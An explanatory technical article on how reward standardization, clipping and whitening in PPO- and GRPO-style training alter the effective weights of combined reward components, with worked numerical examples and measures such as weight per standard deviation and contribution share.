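# How reward normalization, clipping and whitening change the real weights in a combined reinforcement-learning objective

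## Background: from several rewards to one policy update

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scoring procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers apply this method to language models after the initial training on text. The reward may come from a second model that has learned human preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from a program that checks the answer.

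Developers often want more than one thing from a response. In *GDPO* (2026), Liu, Dong and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA trained models to call software tools with one reward for a correct call and another for the right format. For mathematics they rewarded accuracy and short answers, and for programming they used three rewards, covering accuracy, length and bugs. Each such reward or penalty is a component of the training signal, and the number that the developer states as its multiplier is its declared weight. The standard approach, which *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) sets out formally, combines the components into a single score:

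r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here r₁ to rₙ are the component scores of one response and w₁ to wₙ are the declared weights. The training code may shift the numbers, rescale them or cut off the extremes before and after it computes the weighted sum, and each of these steps can change how much a component counts. Correctness with a declared weight of 0.8 may therefore not count four times as much as style with a declared weight of 0.2.

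### How scores become an update

A training step starts with a prompt. The model being trained, called the policy, samples one or more responses, and each reward component scores every response. Suppose a response scores 1 for correctness and 0.5 for style. With the weights above, its total reward is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

Whether that total of 0.9 is good depends on what the model usually scores on this prompt, so the algorithm subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the usual score. The difference is the advantage, which measures how much better or worse than expected the response was. If the baseline is 0.6, the advantage is +0.3, and the algorithm raises the probability of that response. If the baseline is 0.95, the advantage is −0.05, and the algorithm lowers the probability a little.

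The rule that turns advantages into a change in the model is the policy gradient. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give its most common form, which for whole responses reads:

g = E[ A · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is a sampled response, and π(y | x) is the probability that the policy assigns to that response. The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make the response more likely. A is the advantage, and E is an average over the sampled responses. The formula multiplies each response's direction by its advantage and averages the results. A negative advantage reverses the direction, and a response with zero advantage adds nothing to the average.

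The rewards enter this formula only through A. A component's effective weight, or real influence, therefore depends on how far it moves A. Anything that changes A between the scoring and the update can change that weight.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on these methods, shows that subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the response leaves the expected gradient unchanged and only makes its estimate less noisy. If a style scorer adds 5 points to every response, the total reward and the baseline rise by the same amount, so the advantage does not change. Because only differences between responses affect the advantage, a component on which the responses barely differ has little influence before any rescaling, even with a large declared weight.

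### PPO and GRPO

Two algorithms recur throughout this subject, and they differ mainly in where the baseline comes from.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced at OpenAI, learns its baseline with a second network, the value function, which predicts the reward still to come at each point in the response. The advantage measures how much better or worse the result was than that prediction. In language models, each token (a word or piece of a word) gets its own advantage.

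PPO also takes several gradient steps on each batch of responses, so it needs a limit on how far the policy can drift. It compares the new probability of each token with the old one and removes the incentive to push the ratio outside a band, for example 0.8 to 1.2. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average was 0.82 with that band and −0.39 with no limit, lowered by one task on which the policy ended up worse than random. PPO's clipping of probability ratios is separate from reward clipping, which replaces scores beyond a set limit with the limit itself.

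Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no value function. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their mean score as the baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Every token in response i receives the same advantage Aᵢ. The method saves memory because it does not need PPO's value function, which is usually another full copy of the model. In *Lecture 4* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert puts that copy at about 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters. The policy gradient does not require the division, which makes the size of every advantage depend on how the other responses in the group scored.

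Both algorithms can also penalize the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The coefficient β sets the weight of this KL penalty. PPO code usually subtracts the penalty from the reward, while GRPO usually adds it to the loss, which the optimizer minimizes.

### Why engineers normalize

Reward models have arbitrary scales. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI paper on RLHF, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the best of four responses and trained a reward model to predict the choice. The training loss depends only on the differences between the four scores, so adding 10 to all of them doesn't change the loss. The model's zero point is therefore arbitrary, and its unit has no fixed relation to the unit of any other reward component.

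The resulting differences can be large. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reports on reward models of three sizes trained on the same summarization data, with four random seeds each. From smallest to largest, their average scores were 2.1, 0.9 and 4.8, and their standard deviations were 1.66, 1.36 and 1.91. For the middle size, the average varied by about 2.4 points from seed to seed. Subtracting the baseline would remove the shift in the average but leave the spread unchanged. If a developer replaced the middle model with the largest one, kept its declared weight and normalized nothing, that component's scores would spread about 40 percent wider in the total.

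Scores from hand-written rules aren't comparable either. In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiment, the format reward is 0 or 1, while the correctness reward ranges from −3 to 3. With equal weights, correctness can therefore change the combined reward by six times as much as format can.

The usual remedy is to standardize the scores by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, so that they average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Ziegler and colleagues did this to their reward model to keep its scale consistent across training. In some runs they retrained the reward model 19 times while the policy was learning. Without standardization, each new version could have had a different scale, changing the balance between the reward and the KL penalty.

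The other reason to normalize is stability. The advantage multiplies the update, so a batch with extreme scores produces an extreme step. PPO's ratio limit does not prevent this, because the ratio is exactly 1 at the first gradient step on a batch and the limit has no effect there. Lambert explains that advantages are standardized over each batch because batches with uniformly high or low rewards can otherwise produce outsized gradients. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) notes that shifting the rewards does not change the ranking of responses but can raise the variance of the gradient enough to destabilize training.

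How much any one normalizer helps is less clear. Liu and colleagues found that training occasionally failed to converge when they removed the batch-level step from their method. But *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found that PPO trained similarly with and without reward scaling. Normalization is probably best seen as a convention with decent reasons behind it, and its implementation varies between codebases.

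Their vocabulary differs too. Lambert's textbook uses "normalization" for rescaling scores to between 0 and 1 and "whitening" for giving them zero mean and unit variance. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) uses "reward normalization" for standardizing with constants that stay fixed during training, and "reward whitening" for rescaling within each batch. The whitening function in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* can add the mean back after dividing by the standard deviation, so its output may not average 0. In statistics, whitening also removes correlations between variables, but the RLHF functions of that name do not. A declaration that mentions only "whitened rewards" could refer to any of these.

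### Where a score can change on its way to the update

A component's score can pass through five places, in this order:

1. Inside the reward model. Engineers can build the adjustment into the scorer before the policy starts training. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* describes a bias term in the model's final layer, set so that the reference summaries average 0. Someone who reads only the training loop will not find it there.

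2. On each component, before the weighted sum. Here the code can clip a score or standardize it. Standardizing each component and then adding the weighted results is the component-first order. The *ABot-OCR Technical Report* (2026), on a model that transcribes documents, describes this order for its four rewards.

3. On the total, after the weighted sum. Adding the weighted components and then standardizing the sum is the total-first order, and it is what happens when a developer passes a combined score to ordinary GRPO. Most open-source PPO code also standardizes the score at about this point and only then subtracts the KL penalty, according to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025).

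4. On the advantage. PPO implementations commonly standardize advantages over a batch or a smaller minibatch. Some clip them as well, and *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* found that a tight limit on advantages can have much the same effect as clipping rewards.

5. In the loss. PPO's ratio limit acts here, and so does GRPO's KL penalty. The way the code averages over tokens matters as well. In an example from Lambert, a response of four tokens and one of seven have the same advantage, and averaging within each response gives every token of the shorter one a gradient of 0.25, against 0.14 for the longer one.

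With a single reward, standardizing the component is the same as standardizing the total, so code written for one reward does not need to specify whether to standardize before or after summing. A developer who adds a second reward makes that choice, perhaps without noticing.

### What two stated weights leave open

The earlier declaration "0.8 correctness, 0.2 style" can describe three different training objectives, depending on how the code processes the scores. Suppose correctness is 0 or 1 and style is scored from 0 to 10. If the code weights the raw scores and adds them, a correct answer gains 0.8 and the best style gains 2.0, so a wrong answer written well can score higher than a correct one written badly. If the code caps style scores at 5, the largest possible gain from style falls to 1.0. If it standardizes each component first, a rise of one standard deviation adds 0.8 for correctness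 and 0.2 for style, which is closer to what the declaration suggests.

Even after each component is standardized, a weighted sum counts the variation shared by positively correlated rewards once for each reward, as Olaleye, Moribo and Meribe (2026) point out in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*. If well-written answers also tend to be correct, part of the declared weight on style also pushes the policy towards correctness.

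The *ABot-OCR Technical Report* briefly specifies both the reward weights and the order of operations. It gives the weights for text, formulas, tables and structure as 1.0 : 0.8 : 0.8 : 0.5, and states that the code standardizes each reward within the group, combines them, and then rescales the result over the minibatch. A reader who knows this order can begin to calculate the weights' effect.

A small change in this code can redirect a whole training run. Ziegler and colleagues describe a bug, introduced while tidying their code, that flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Because the KL penalty flipped too, the text stayed fluent while the model learned to produce what human raters had marked lowest, which was sexually explicit writing. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed only when it had finished. A changed normalizer can be harder to spot in the output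 than a flipped sign, because it may only shift the balance between two reasonable aims.

Outside auditors care about these steps because changing a normalizer can shift a model's goals without changing the declared weights, so an auditor who compares only those weights across two versions would miss the change.

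## Calculating the effective weight of each reward

To detect such a change, an auditor has to calculate how much each component affects the advantage. This requires the raw component scores for a sample of responses, the declared weights and the order of operations. The calculation is simplest for ordinary GRPO, which adds up the weighted components before normalizing the total.

### An example with four responses

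Suppose the policy answers one prompt four times. A checker scores correctness as 0 or 1, a second scorer rates style from 0 to 10, and the declared weights are 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for style.

| Response | Correctness | Style | Weighted total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.45 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1.6 | +1.34 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.4 | −1.34 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 1.2 | +0.45 |

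The totals average 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.447. (All standard deviations here are population standard deviations, which divide the sum of squared deviations by the number of responses, four.) Each advantage is the response's total minus 1.0, divided by 0.447.

Response 1 is correct but has a negative advantage, so the algorithm makes it less likely. Response 4 is wrong but has a positive advantage, so the algorithm makes it more likely. A reader would probably not expect this from the declared weights alone. It happens because the style scores in this group vary much more than the correctness scores, with a standard deviation of 2.24 compared with 0.5.

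### Weight per point

Written out by component, the total-first advantage of response i is:

Aᵢ = [ w₁(r₁ᵢ − r̄₁) + … + wₙ(rₙᵢ − r̄ₙ) ] / σ_total

Here r̄ₖ is the group's mean score on component k, and σ_total is the standard deviation of the weighted totals. If one response gains a point on component k while the means and σ_total stay fixed, its advantage rises by the weight per point:

weight per point = wₖ / σ_total

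In the example, the effective weights are 0.8 / 0.447 = 1.79 for correctness and 0.2 / 0.447 = 0.45 for style, so the ratio is still the declared 4 to 1. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) explain in *CorrGRPO* that this holds generally because all components share one denominator, which changes the size of the advantages but not the relative weights in the numerator.

The condition that the means and σ_total stay fixed matters in small groups. If response 3 became correct, the mean total would rise to 1.2 and the standard deviation would fall to 0.283. Its advantage would go from −1.34 to 0, a gain of 1.34 rather than the 1.79 given by the formula. In a group of 64, changing one score barely affects the mean or standard deviation, so the formula is closer to the real change.

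### Weight per standard deviation

One point of correctness is the whole distance between wrong and right, while one point of style is a tenth of the scale. A fairer comparison looks at how far each component separates the responses that the policy actually produced. To make it, write each score as a number of its own standard deviations from the mean, zₖᵢ = (rₖᵢ − r̄ₖ) / σₖ, and substitute this into the formula for the advantage:

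Aᵢ = (w₁σ₁ / σ_total) z₁ᵢ + … + (wₙσₙ / σ_total) zₙᵢ

The number in front of each z is the weight per standard deviation:

weight per standard deviation = wₖσₖ / σ_total

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues prove this in Theorem A.3 of *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026). Their weights are multipliers that the algorithm adjusts during training to enforce constraints, but the algebra is the same for fixed weights. A penalty enters with a minus sign.

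For the four responses, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.447 = 0.89 for correctness and 0.2 × 2.236 / 0.447 = 1.00 for style. A typical difference in style therefore moves the advantage slightly more than a typical difference in correctness. This is because the style scores spread 4.5 times as widely as the correctness scores, while the declared weight on correctness is only 4 times the weight on style.

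A developer can also choose the effective weights first and solve for the declared weights. For correctness to count four times as much as style per standard deviation in this group, the declared weights would have to be about 0.947 for correctness and 0.053 for style. These values hold only while the two spreads do not change.

*OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in practice. They trained a model to transcribe document pages, using a reward with 34 components grouped under hand-tuned weights. In one run, the text-formatting component became the largest single contributor to the ranking of responses within ten steps. The table component's contribution fell by half, and the table scores got worse. The page-content component barely varied between responses, so it rarely decided the ranking.

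### Correlation with the advantage, and contribution share

Weight per standard deviation does not account for the correlations that often exist between components. In the example, correct responses average 2 for style and wrong ones average 4, so an update that favours style also tends to favour wrong answers.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, take this into account by asking how closely a component's score tracks the final advantage. Their Theorem 1 covers an unweighted sum of rewards, so the declared weights have to go into the rewards first. Let sₖ = wₖσₖ be the standard deviation of component k after weighting. Let Xₖ be the sum of its covariances with all the other weighted components. The theorem then reads:

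Corr(rₖ, A) = (sₖ² + Xₖ) / (σ_total · sₖ)

The covariance of a weighted component with the total is the component's own variance, sₖ², plus Xₖ, the sum of its covariances with the other components. Standardizing the total divides this covariance by σ_total and gives the resulting advantage a standard deviation of 1. Dividing by sₖ then gives the correlation between the component and the advantage.

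The term Xₖ is positive when a component tends to rise and fall with the others and negative when it tends to move against them. When Xₖ is zero, the correlation equals sₖ / σ_total, which is the weight per standard deviation. Ichihara and colleagues describe their result in words as this ratio, which is accurate only for uncorrelated rewards. For two independent rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, as in their simulation, the formula gives correlations of 0.20 and 0.98, so the second reward almost entirely determines the advantage.

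In the four-response example, the variances after weighting are 0.16 for correctness and 0.20 for style, and their covariance is −0.08. The correlation with the advantage is (0.16 − 0.08) / (0.447 × 0.4) = 0.45 for correctness and (0.20 − 0.08) / (0.447 × 0.447) = 0.60 for style. The negative covariance halves the figure for correctness, which would be 0.89 without the −0.08 in the numerator.

The theorem assumes an infinitely large group. In practice, as Ichihara and colleagues note, the code estimates the statistics from a few responses, and the correlation varies from group to group. The formula is still correct for each group if all the statistics come from that group. But one group of four or eight responses is weak evidence about a whole training run, so an auditor should average over many prompts.

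The same quantities give the contribution share. The variance of the total is the sum of all the variances and covariances of the weighted components. Adding sₖ² + Xₖ over all components gives exactly this sum, so each component's part of it is:

contribution share = (sₖ² + Xₖ) / σ_total²

The shares always add up to 1. Here they are 0.08 / 0.20 = 40% for correctness and 0.12 / 0.20 = 60% for style, although the declared split is 80 to 20. A component's share also equals its weight per standard deviation times its correlation with the advantage, which provides a check. For correctness, this gives 0.89 × 0.45 = 0.40.

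| Measure | Correctness | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Declared weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Weight per point | 1.79 | 0.45 |
| Weight per standard deviation | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Correlation with the advantage | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Contribution share | 40% | 60% |

Splitting the covariance of two components equally between them is a convention, and it affects the figures. Hu and colleagues give an example with four responses and three rewards, where the third reward varies on a much larger scale than the others. They report that its variance alone is 91.1% of the variance of the total. Including its covariances with the other two rewards brings its contribution share to 93.3%, and the other two get 3.3% each.

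### Why no single measure is the influence

Weight per point uses the units that the developer chose. If the developer decides that a correct answer is worth four points of style, the total-first order keeps that ratio in every group, and the odd result in the example is what the developer asked for. Response 4 beats response 1 because it is six style points ahead, and six points at 0.2 each outweigh one correct answer at 0.8. The developer may not have expected style scores to differ by six points.

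However, this number depends on the scoring scale. If the scorer rated style from 0 to 100 and the developer cut the weight to 0.02, style's weight per point would fall tenfold, but the training would not change.

Weight per standard deviation doesn't depend on units, but it changes with the policy. When half of the answers are correct, correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5. When 99 in 100 are correct, the standard deviation is about 0.1, and the weight per standard deviation falls with it unless σ_total falls just as fast. A low value can be acceptable for a penalty on a rare but serious failure, which hardly varies across ordinary responses. The designer may care only about how much the penalty lowers the reward when the failure occurs, and weight per point is a better measure of that.

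Contribution share accounts for the overlap between components, but it can be negative. If the developer changes the weights in the example to 0.6 and 0.4, the totals become 0.6, 2.2, 0.8 and 2.4. The correct responses now average 1.4 and the wrong ones 1.6, so correctness has a share of −5% and style has 105%.

The correctness reward has a negative share, but its weight per standard deviation is still positive, at 0.37, and any response that became correct would gain. The share is negative because style outweighs correctness and the style scores in this group favour the wrong answers. A claim that correctness makes up 40% of the reward is therefore hard to interpret without a stated measure.

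### Gradient share

All of these measures stop at the advantage, but the update also depends on the direction by which the policy gradient multiplies each response's advantage. Girgis and colleagues write the total-first update so that each component has its own term:

g = (w₁N₁ + … + wₙNₙ) / σ_total

Nₖ is (rₖᵢ − r̄ₖ) times the direction of response i, averaged over the group. Each term is a vector with as many entries as the model has parameters. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *ORPG* that the lengths of such vectors determine how much each contributes to the sum, and the angle between them determines whether they reinforce or oppose each other.

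One way to express this as a share is to write gₖ for component k's term, wₖNₖ / σ_total, and to measure how much of the full update lies along it:

gradient share = (gₖ · g) / (g · g)

These shares also add up to 1. They would equal the contribution shares if the directions of all responses were equally long and at right angles to one another, which they won't be in a real model. Suppose the directions in the four-response example are at right angles, but the one for response 2 is twice as long as the others. The gradient shares are then 55% for correctness and 45% for style, instead of 40% and 60%, even though the scores and weights are unchanged. If every response had the same direction, a component's term would be zero, because the positive and negative deviations from its mean would cancel.

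*CompoWorld* (AllSpark Team, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a reward built from a checklist. Its method gives larger weights to the criteria that the sampled responses fail more often. The paper shows that these weights multiply the gradient terms, but a larger weight does not always produce a larger weighted term, because the term's size also depends on the sampled outcomes. For example, if every response fails a criterion, its term is zero at any weight.

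There is some evidence that the balance between gradients affects the trained model. Fang and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters to be both helpful and harmless, and calculated a separate gradient for each reward. The two gradients pointed in broadly compatible directions for most of the training, but the longer one could still dominate their sum. When the gradients were compatible, the researchers made their lengths more equal. The average helpfulness score was 5.59 with this step and 5.21 without it, and the harmlessness score was 6.90 with it and 6.71 without it. Both versions used the same advantage formula, so checking that formula alone would not have revealed the difference. The experiment covered only one model and short runs of 100 steps.

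Gradient share is also the hardest measure to calculate. It requires access to the model and a separate gradient calculation for each component, whereas the other measures require only the logged scores and the details of the reward calculation.

### Four tests for any transformation

Normalizers, clips and rescalings come in many versions, but four questions cover what any of them does to the weights:

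1. Does it change the ratio between components?
2. Does it change how much one prompt counts against another?
3. Does it change the balance between the reward and terms outside the normalizer, such as a KL penalty?
4. Does it change any of these over time?

Dividing the total by its standard deviation preserves the ratio between components, because it divides them all by the same number. A step that multiplies components by different numbers changes the ratio and can be easy to miss. Rangapur and colleagues group the components into panels, and their code rescales the panel weights to sum to one. Moving the component for mathematical formulas into its own panel cut its effective weight by a factor of four.

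The total-first order does change the balance between prompts, because each group has its own σ_total. Suppose all four answers to a second prompt are wrong and have style scores of 2, 3, 2 and 3. The standard deviation of the totals is 0.1, so style has a weight of 2.0 per point, more than four times the 0.45 for the first prompt.

According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), for a single reward of 0 or 1, the size of a prompt's update is proportional to σ² without dividing by σ, the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards, and proportional to σ with the division. A prompt with half of its answers correct has a σ of 0.5, and one with a tenth correct has a σ of 0.3. The σ² factor is therefore 2.8 times as large for the first prompt as for the second, and the σ factor is 1.7 times as large.

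Hu and colleagues propose a method that keeps the numerator of the advantage but replaces the covariances in the denominator with correlations. In the four-response example, this raises the denominator from 0.447 to 1.05. All four advantages shrink by 57%, so the ratio of correctness to style stays the same, but this prompt now has less weight relative to other prompts.

However, different rewards can vary on different prompts. If the style reward varies mostly on prompts with a small σ_total, dividing by σ_total raises its influence over the whole batch, even though the ratio within each group stays at 4 to 1. An auditor should therefore check the ratio over the batch as well as within a group.

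Normalization doesn't rescale terms outside the normalizer, such as a KL penalty in the loss. Dividing the total rewards by 0.447 therefore multiplies the reward's weight by 2.24 but leaves the KL coefficient β unchanged. For the second prompt, the reward's weight is multiplied by 10. If a developer had chosen β for raw rewards, the penalty would now be much weaker relative to the reward.

The effective weights can change unintentionally during training because the standard deviations change as the policy learns. Some methods also change the weights on purpose. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* standardizes each component and then multiplies its declared weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the fraction of the component's possible range that the average response has already reached and γ sets the strength of the adjustment. If format and correctness start with equal weights, format has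 reached 90% of its range, correctness has reached 40%, and γ is 1, the factors are 0.1 and 0.6. Format then has one sixth of the weight of correctness.

This can reverse the training signal for a response. For example, a response that is 1.5 standard deviations above average on format and 1 below average on correctness has a combined advantage of +0.5 when both weights are fixed at 1. With the adjusted weights, its advantage is 0.15 − 0.6 = −0.45, so the algorithm discourages a response that it would otherwise have encouraged. The paper derives the exact value of γ at which the sign flips, about 0.23 in this case.

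A constant factor that multiplies the entire update changes none of the four balances and acts like a change in the learning rate. One such factor arises because the group mean includes the response's own score, which multiplies the expected gradient by (G − 1)/G for a group of G responses. *Iterative Critique-and-Routing Controller for Multi-Agent Systems with Heterogeneous LLMs* (2026) derives this factor and notes that the learning rate can absorb it. This equivalence holds only if the factor is the same for every prompt and training step and multiplies every term. If the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, the factor applies only to the reward. For groups of four, the factor is 0.75, so the penalty becomes a third stronger relative to the reward.

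## Standardizing the total reward

Versions of total-first code differ in what they subtract from the weighted total and what they divide it by. They all keep the declared ratio between components within a group, but when one component stops varying, the division can completely cancel another component's declared weight.

### Four ways to scale the total

GRPO takes the mean and standard deviation from the group. *REINFORCE++* (2025) takes both from the whole training batch, because they are nearly constant in a batch of about a thousand responses. A variant for several responses per prompt subtracts the group mean, then standardizes over the batch. The *REINFORCE++* documentation page for the RLinf training library gives sample settings of 8,192 prompts with one response each for the basic method and 512 prompts with 16 responses each for the variant.

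*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), which subtracts the group mean from each reward but does not divide by the group's standard deviation. The paper argues that this division, which GRPO uses, gives some questions more weight than others. Dr. GRPO also drops GRPO's division by response length.

We can compare the versions on a batch of two prompts. Prompt 1 is the four-response example, with total rewards of 0.8, 1.6, 0.4 and 1.2. Prompt 2 is the earlier example with four wrong answers, whose totals are 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6.

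| Version | Subtracts | Divides by | Style weight per point, prompt 1 | Style weight per point, prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Group mean | 0.447 for prompt 1, 0.1 for prompt 2 | 0.45 | 2.00 |
| REINFORCE++ | Batch mean | 0.409 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| REINFORCE++ with group mean | Group mean | 0.324 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Dr. GRPO | Group mean | No division | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Correctness has four times the weight per point of style in every case. The two batch denominators differ because 0.409 includes the gap between the prompts' average totals, 1.0 and 0.5, while the variant removes that gap before computing the standard deviation. The phrase "the batch standard deviation" alone could mean either, and here the choice changes the weights by 26%.

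Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch scales the rewards for all prompts in a training step by the same factor, so it acts much like a change in the learning rate. However, the factor changes as the policy learns, and it does not rescale a KL penalty kept outside the normalized reward.

### How the division reweights prompts

For a single pass-or-fail reward, the effect of GRPO's division has a simple formula. Suppose the policy passes a prompt with probability p, so the mean reward is p. A pass is 1 − p above the mean and a fail is p below it. The variance is therefore:

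p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies each advantage by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the prompt's success rate. This factor is 2 when p is 50% and about 4.6 when p is 5% or 95%, so it amplifies advantages on very easy prompts as much as on very hard ones.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* shows that the division also changes what training maximizes, from the average success rate to, for large groups, the average of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the success rate on a prompt. The slope of that function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so going from 5% to 6% counts about twice as much as going from 50% to 51%. For a dataset of 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates, the paper calculates that the division raises the very easy and very hard prompts' share of the gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%.

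Small groups limit the effect. In a group of eight, the factor peaks at about 3.0, when exactly one response differs from the rest. At a success rate of 5%, two thirds of groups of eight contain no correct answer and contribute nothing. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured both effects in training with groups of this size. Among groups whose rewards varied, the average factor was 2.84 for a set of hard prompts and 2.43 for easy ones. But the hard prompts contributed to an average of only 2.14 steps per run, compared with 5.26 for the easy ones. How often a group's rewards varied therefore mattered more than the size of the factor.

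When the reward has several components, reweighting prompts also shifts the balance between them. In the batch of two prompts, style accounts for 62% of the variance of the totals around their group means. GRPO gives both groups a variance of 1, so prompt 2, where only style varies, counts as much as prompt 1. Style's contribution share rises to 80%, the average of 60% for prompt 1 and 100% for prompt 2.

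### When a declared weight cancels

The most serious case for a declaration arises when the main component is saturated. Suppose the total is correctness plus 0.01 times a brevity score ℓ, which runs from 0 for a long answer to 1 for a short one. If every response in the group is correct, only brevity varies:

Rᵢ − R̄ = 0.01 (ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)

σ_total = 0.01 σ_ℓ

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / σ_total = (ℓᵢ − ℓ̄) / σ_ℓ

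The 0.01 appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. A declared weight of 1 or 0.0001 would give the same advantages.

For example, four correct answers with brevity scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have totals of 1.002, 1.004, 1.006 and 1.008. Their standard deviation is 0.0022, so their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. These advantages are the same size as those in the earlier four-response example, where correctness and style both varied. The algorithm therefore pushes down the probability of the longest correct answer as strongly as it did for the worst answer in that example.

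Brevity's weight per standard deviation is 1 in the all-correct group. It is about 0.0045, less than 1/200 as much, in a group where half of the answers are correct and brevity has the same spread but no correlation with correctness.

Groups in which every response is correct become more common as the model improves. With eight responses per prompt, the chance that all are correct is 0.4% when the success rate is 50% and 66% when it is 95%. A length term that starts as a tie-breaker can therefore decide the ranking in most groups by the end of training.

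The same happens when every answer is wrong. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the cancellation for a reward for agreeing with the group's majority answer. The weight of the auxiliary reward approximately cancels when all responses agree, even on a wrong answer, but generally does not when some disagree.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) recommends multiplying the task reward by a length term instead of adding one, so that length counts for little when the task reward is low. With a pass-or-fail reward, this removes the length signal from groups in which every answer is wrong. Multiplying doesn't help when every answer is correct, because the reward then varies only with length, and dividing by the standard deviation still scales that variation to unit variance. Standardizing each component first doesn't help in this case either, as *CONCUR* (2026)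 shows.

Standardization can also cancel a bonus that a developer intended to matter. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a bonus that multiplies the reward of every correct response in a group by the same factor, 1 + C. The numerator and the standard deviation both grow by that factor, so the advantages barely depend on C.

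### The small constant and a floor under the denominator

Most code adds a small constant, ε, to the denominator so that it never divides by zero. In an all-correct group, brevity's weight per standard deviation is then:

0.01 σ_ℓ / (0.01 σ_ℓ + ε)

With the four brevity scores above, the weight is 0.96 for ε = 0.0001 and 0.18 for ε = 0.01. The constant therefore limits the amplification only if it is at least about as large as the weighted spread. If the code instead adds ε = 0.0001 to the variance before taking the square root, the weight drops from 0.96 to 0.22. A declaration with small secondary weights should therefore give the value of ε and its place in the formula.

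*Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), a report by Alibaba's MAI Team on a model that plans tasks on mobile phones, uses a much larger lower limit. The reward for each attempt is 1 for success and 0 for failure. In groups with a success rate of at least p_high, the code also subtracts a weighted penalty for long reasoning and unnecessary tool calls. For these groups, the denominator is the larger of the group's own standard deviation and a floor:

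σ_anchor = √(p_high (1 − p_high))

The floor is the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail reward when the success rate equals p_high. As the success rate rises above p_high, the denominator stays near that value instead of shrinking towards zero. If p_high were 0.9, the floor would be 0.3, and the brevity term from the earlier example would have a weight per standard deviation of 0.0075 in an all-correct group. Doubling the term's declared weight would double that to 0.015. The floor does not change the ratio between components' weights, because all components still share the same denominator.

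The team trained a model with 27 billion parameters in four environments. The complete method had similar training accuracy to ordinary reinforcement learning, and its outputs were 32.5% shorter at the last step plotted. Without the floor, outputs were shorter still, but accuracy levelled off lower. This would be expected from the cancellation, although the evidence is smoothed training curves for one model. The method also lets a language model reset p_high and the reward weights at regular intervals, so an outsider would need a log of those settings to reconstruct the effective weights.

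### Replacing covariances with correlations

Covariances between rewards enlarge GRPO's denominator and shrink the advantages when the rewards rise and fall together, and have the opposite effect when the rewards oppose each other. Hu and colleagues consider this adjustment useful but argue that the component with the largest scale dominates it, so their method, CorrGRPO, replaces the covariances with correlations.

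In the three-reward example, the third reward's variance makes up 91.1% of the total reward's variance. The first two rewards have a correlation of 0.98 with each other, but each has a correlation of only 0.11 with the third. The covariances are nearly equal, at 0.171 between the first two and 0.173 between either of them and the third. If the denominator uses correlations, the first two rewards as a pair therefore contribute about nine times as much to it as either pair that includes the third.

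This also prevents the cancellation of small weights. CorrGRPO ignores constant components when it calculates the denominator. If every answer in a group is correct and the reward includes a brevity term, only brevity varies. Its correlation with itself is 1, so the denominator is 1 and the brevity term keeps its declared weight of 0.01. The largest advantage in the brevity example is 0.003, the same as in Dr. GRPO. However, CorrGRPO's denominator does not grow with the declared weights, so doubling all of them doubles every advantage, whereas in GRPO it would barely change them. A declaration for CorrGRPO must therefore give the weights themselves, not just their ratios.

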